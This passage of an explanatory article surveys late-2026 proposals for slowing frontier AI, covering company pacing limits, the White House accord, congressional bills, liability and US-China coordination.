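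OpenAI's leaders published their own plan on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people and to have safeguards ready before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

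A single number would make cheating easier to spot, but only if it tracks what makes models dangerous. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models dangerous and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that improves a model without necessarily making it better at predicting text. He still offered to collaborate. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had already predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

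These proposals support the Chicago economists' explanation of why companies call for rules while racing. A company also gives up little by making them. Amodei's limit on speed would bind Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic, so supporting it does not show that either company is careful. Accepting the embedded evaluators before anyone else had to is better evidence of care.

### What would bind everyone?

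| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 | Does it reach Chinese open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Each company, until it revises its own | Published by at least 12 companies | Only if their developers adopt one |
| White House accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors due by 31 December | No |
| Bills before Congress | Developers within reach of US law | None has passed | Hardly, once the weights are public |
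| Liability | Developers that courts can reach and that can pay | In force, with few precedents | Rarely |
| Agreement with China | Developers in both countries | Steps towards a hotline for incidents | Yes, for future models |

The White House accord is the closest thing to a common standard. Trump signed it with companies on 29 September. By December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government still has to write the minimum standards for companies' internal controls, which are due at the end of January 2027. Breaking the accord would be embarrassing for a company but not illegal.

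The three bills compared in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's two recent doubling times, the length of task that AI can complete would grow between 18-fold and 70-fold in that time.

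Amodei wants any law to leave developers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough. A pandemic caused with the help of AI could cost many trillions of dollars, so even a company worth $1.5 trillion would be unable to pay for the worst harms. Liability works better for smaller accidents, which courts can trace and companies can afford. Common standards would also help, because courts could use them to decide what reasonable care means.

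None of the American measures does much about foreign models. A regulator could not stop people from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, even if it stopped American companies from selling one. This limits how far American developers can slow down together. If they advanced at half their normal speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a lead of six to 12 months would last 12 to 24 months. By the end of that time, the American frontier would be six to 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

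Chinese developers might slow down as well, because they learn from American models and depend partly on American chips. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls for this reason. Caution can also spread to China without a treaty. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its latest model although no American rule required it to. It is unclear whether any American company's example persuaded it.

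Whether an American slowdown would be enough depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who expects safety research to need many years, would pause AI research soon, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If those talks failed, he would resume research but proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

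More than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in October for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). So far, the United States and China have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

An agreement that both sides could verify would also reduce what careful developers spend on precautions. Anthropic bases its recommended security on the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, and says that developers inside one would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If China joined, security, one of the most expensive precautions, could become less demanding. But an agreement could not recall models that people had already downloaded, and criminals would ignore it as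 they do other rules.
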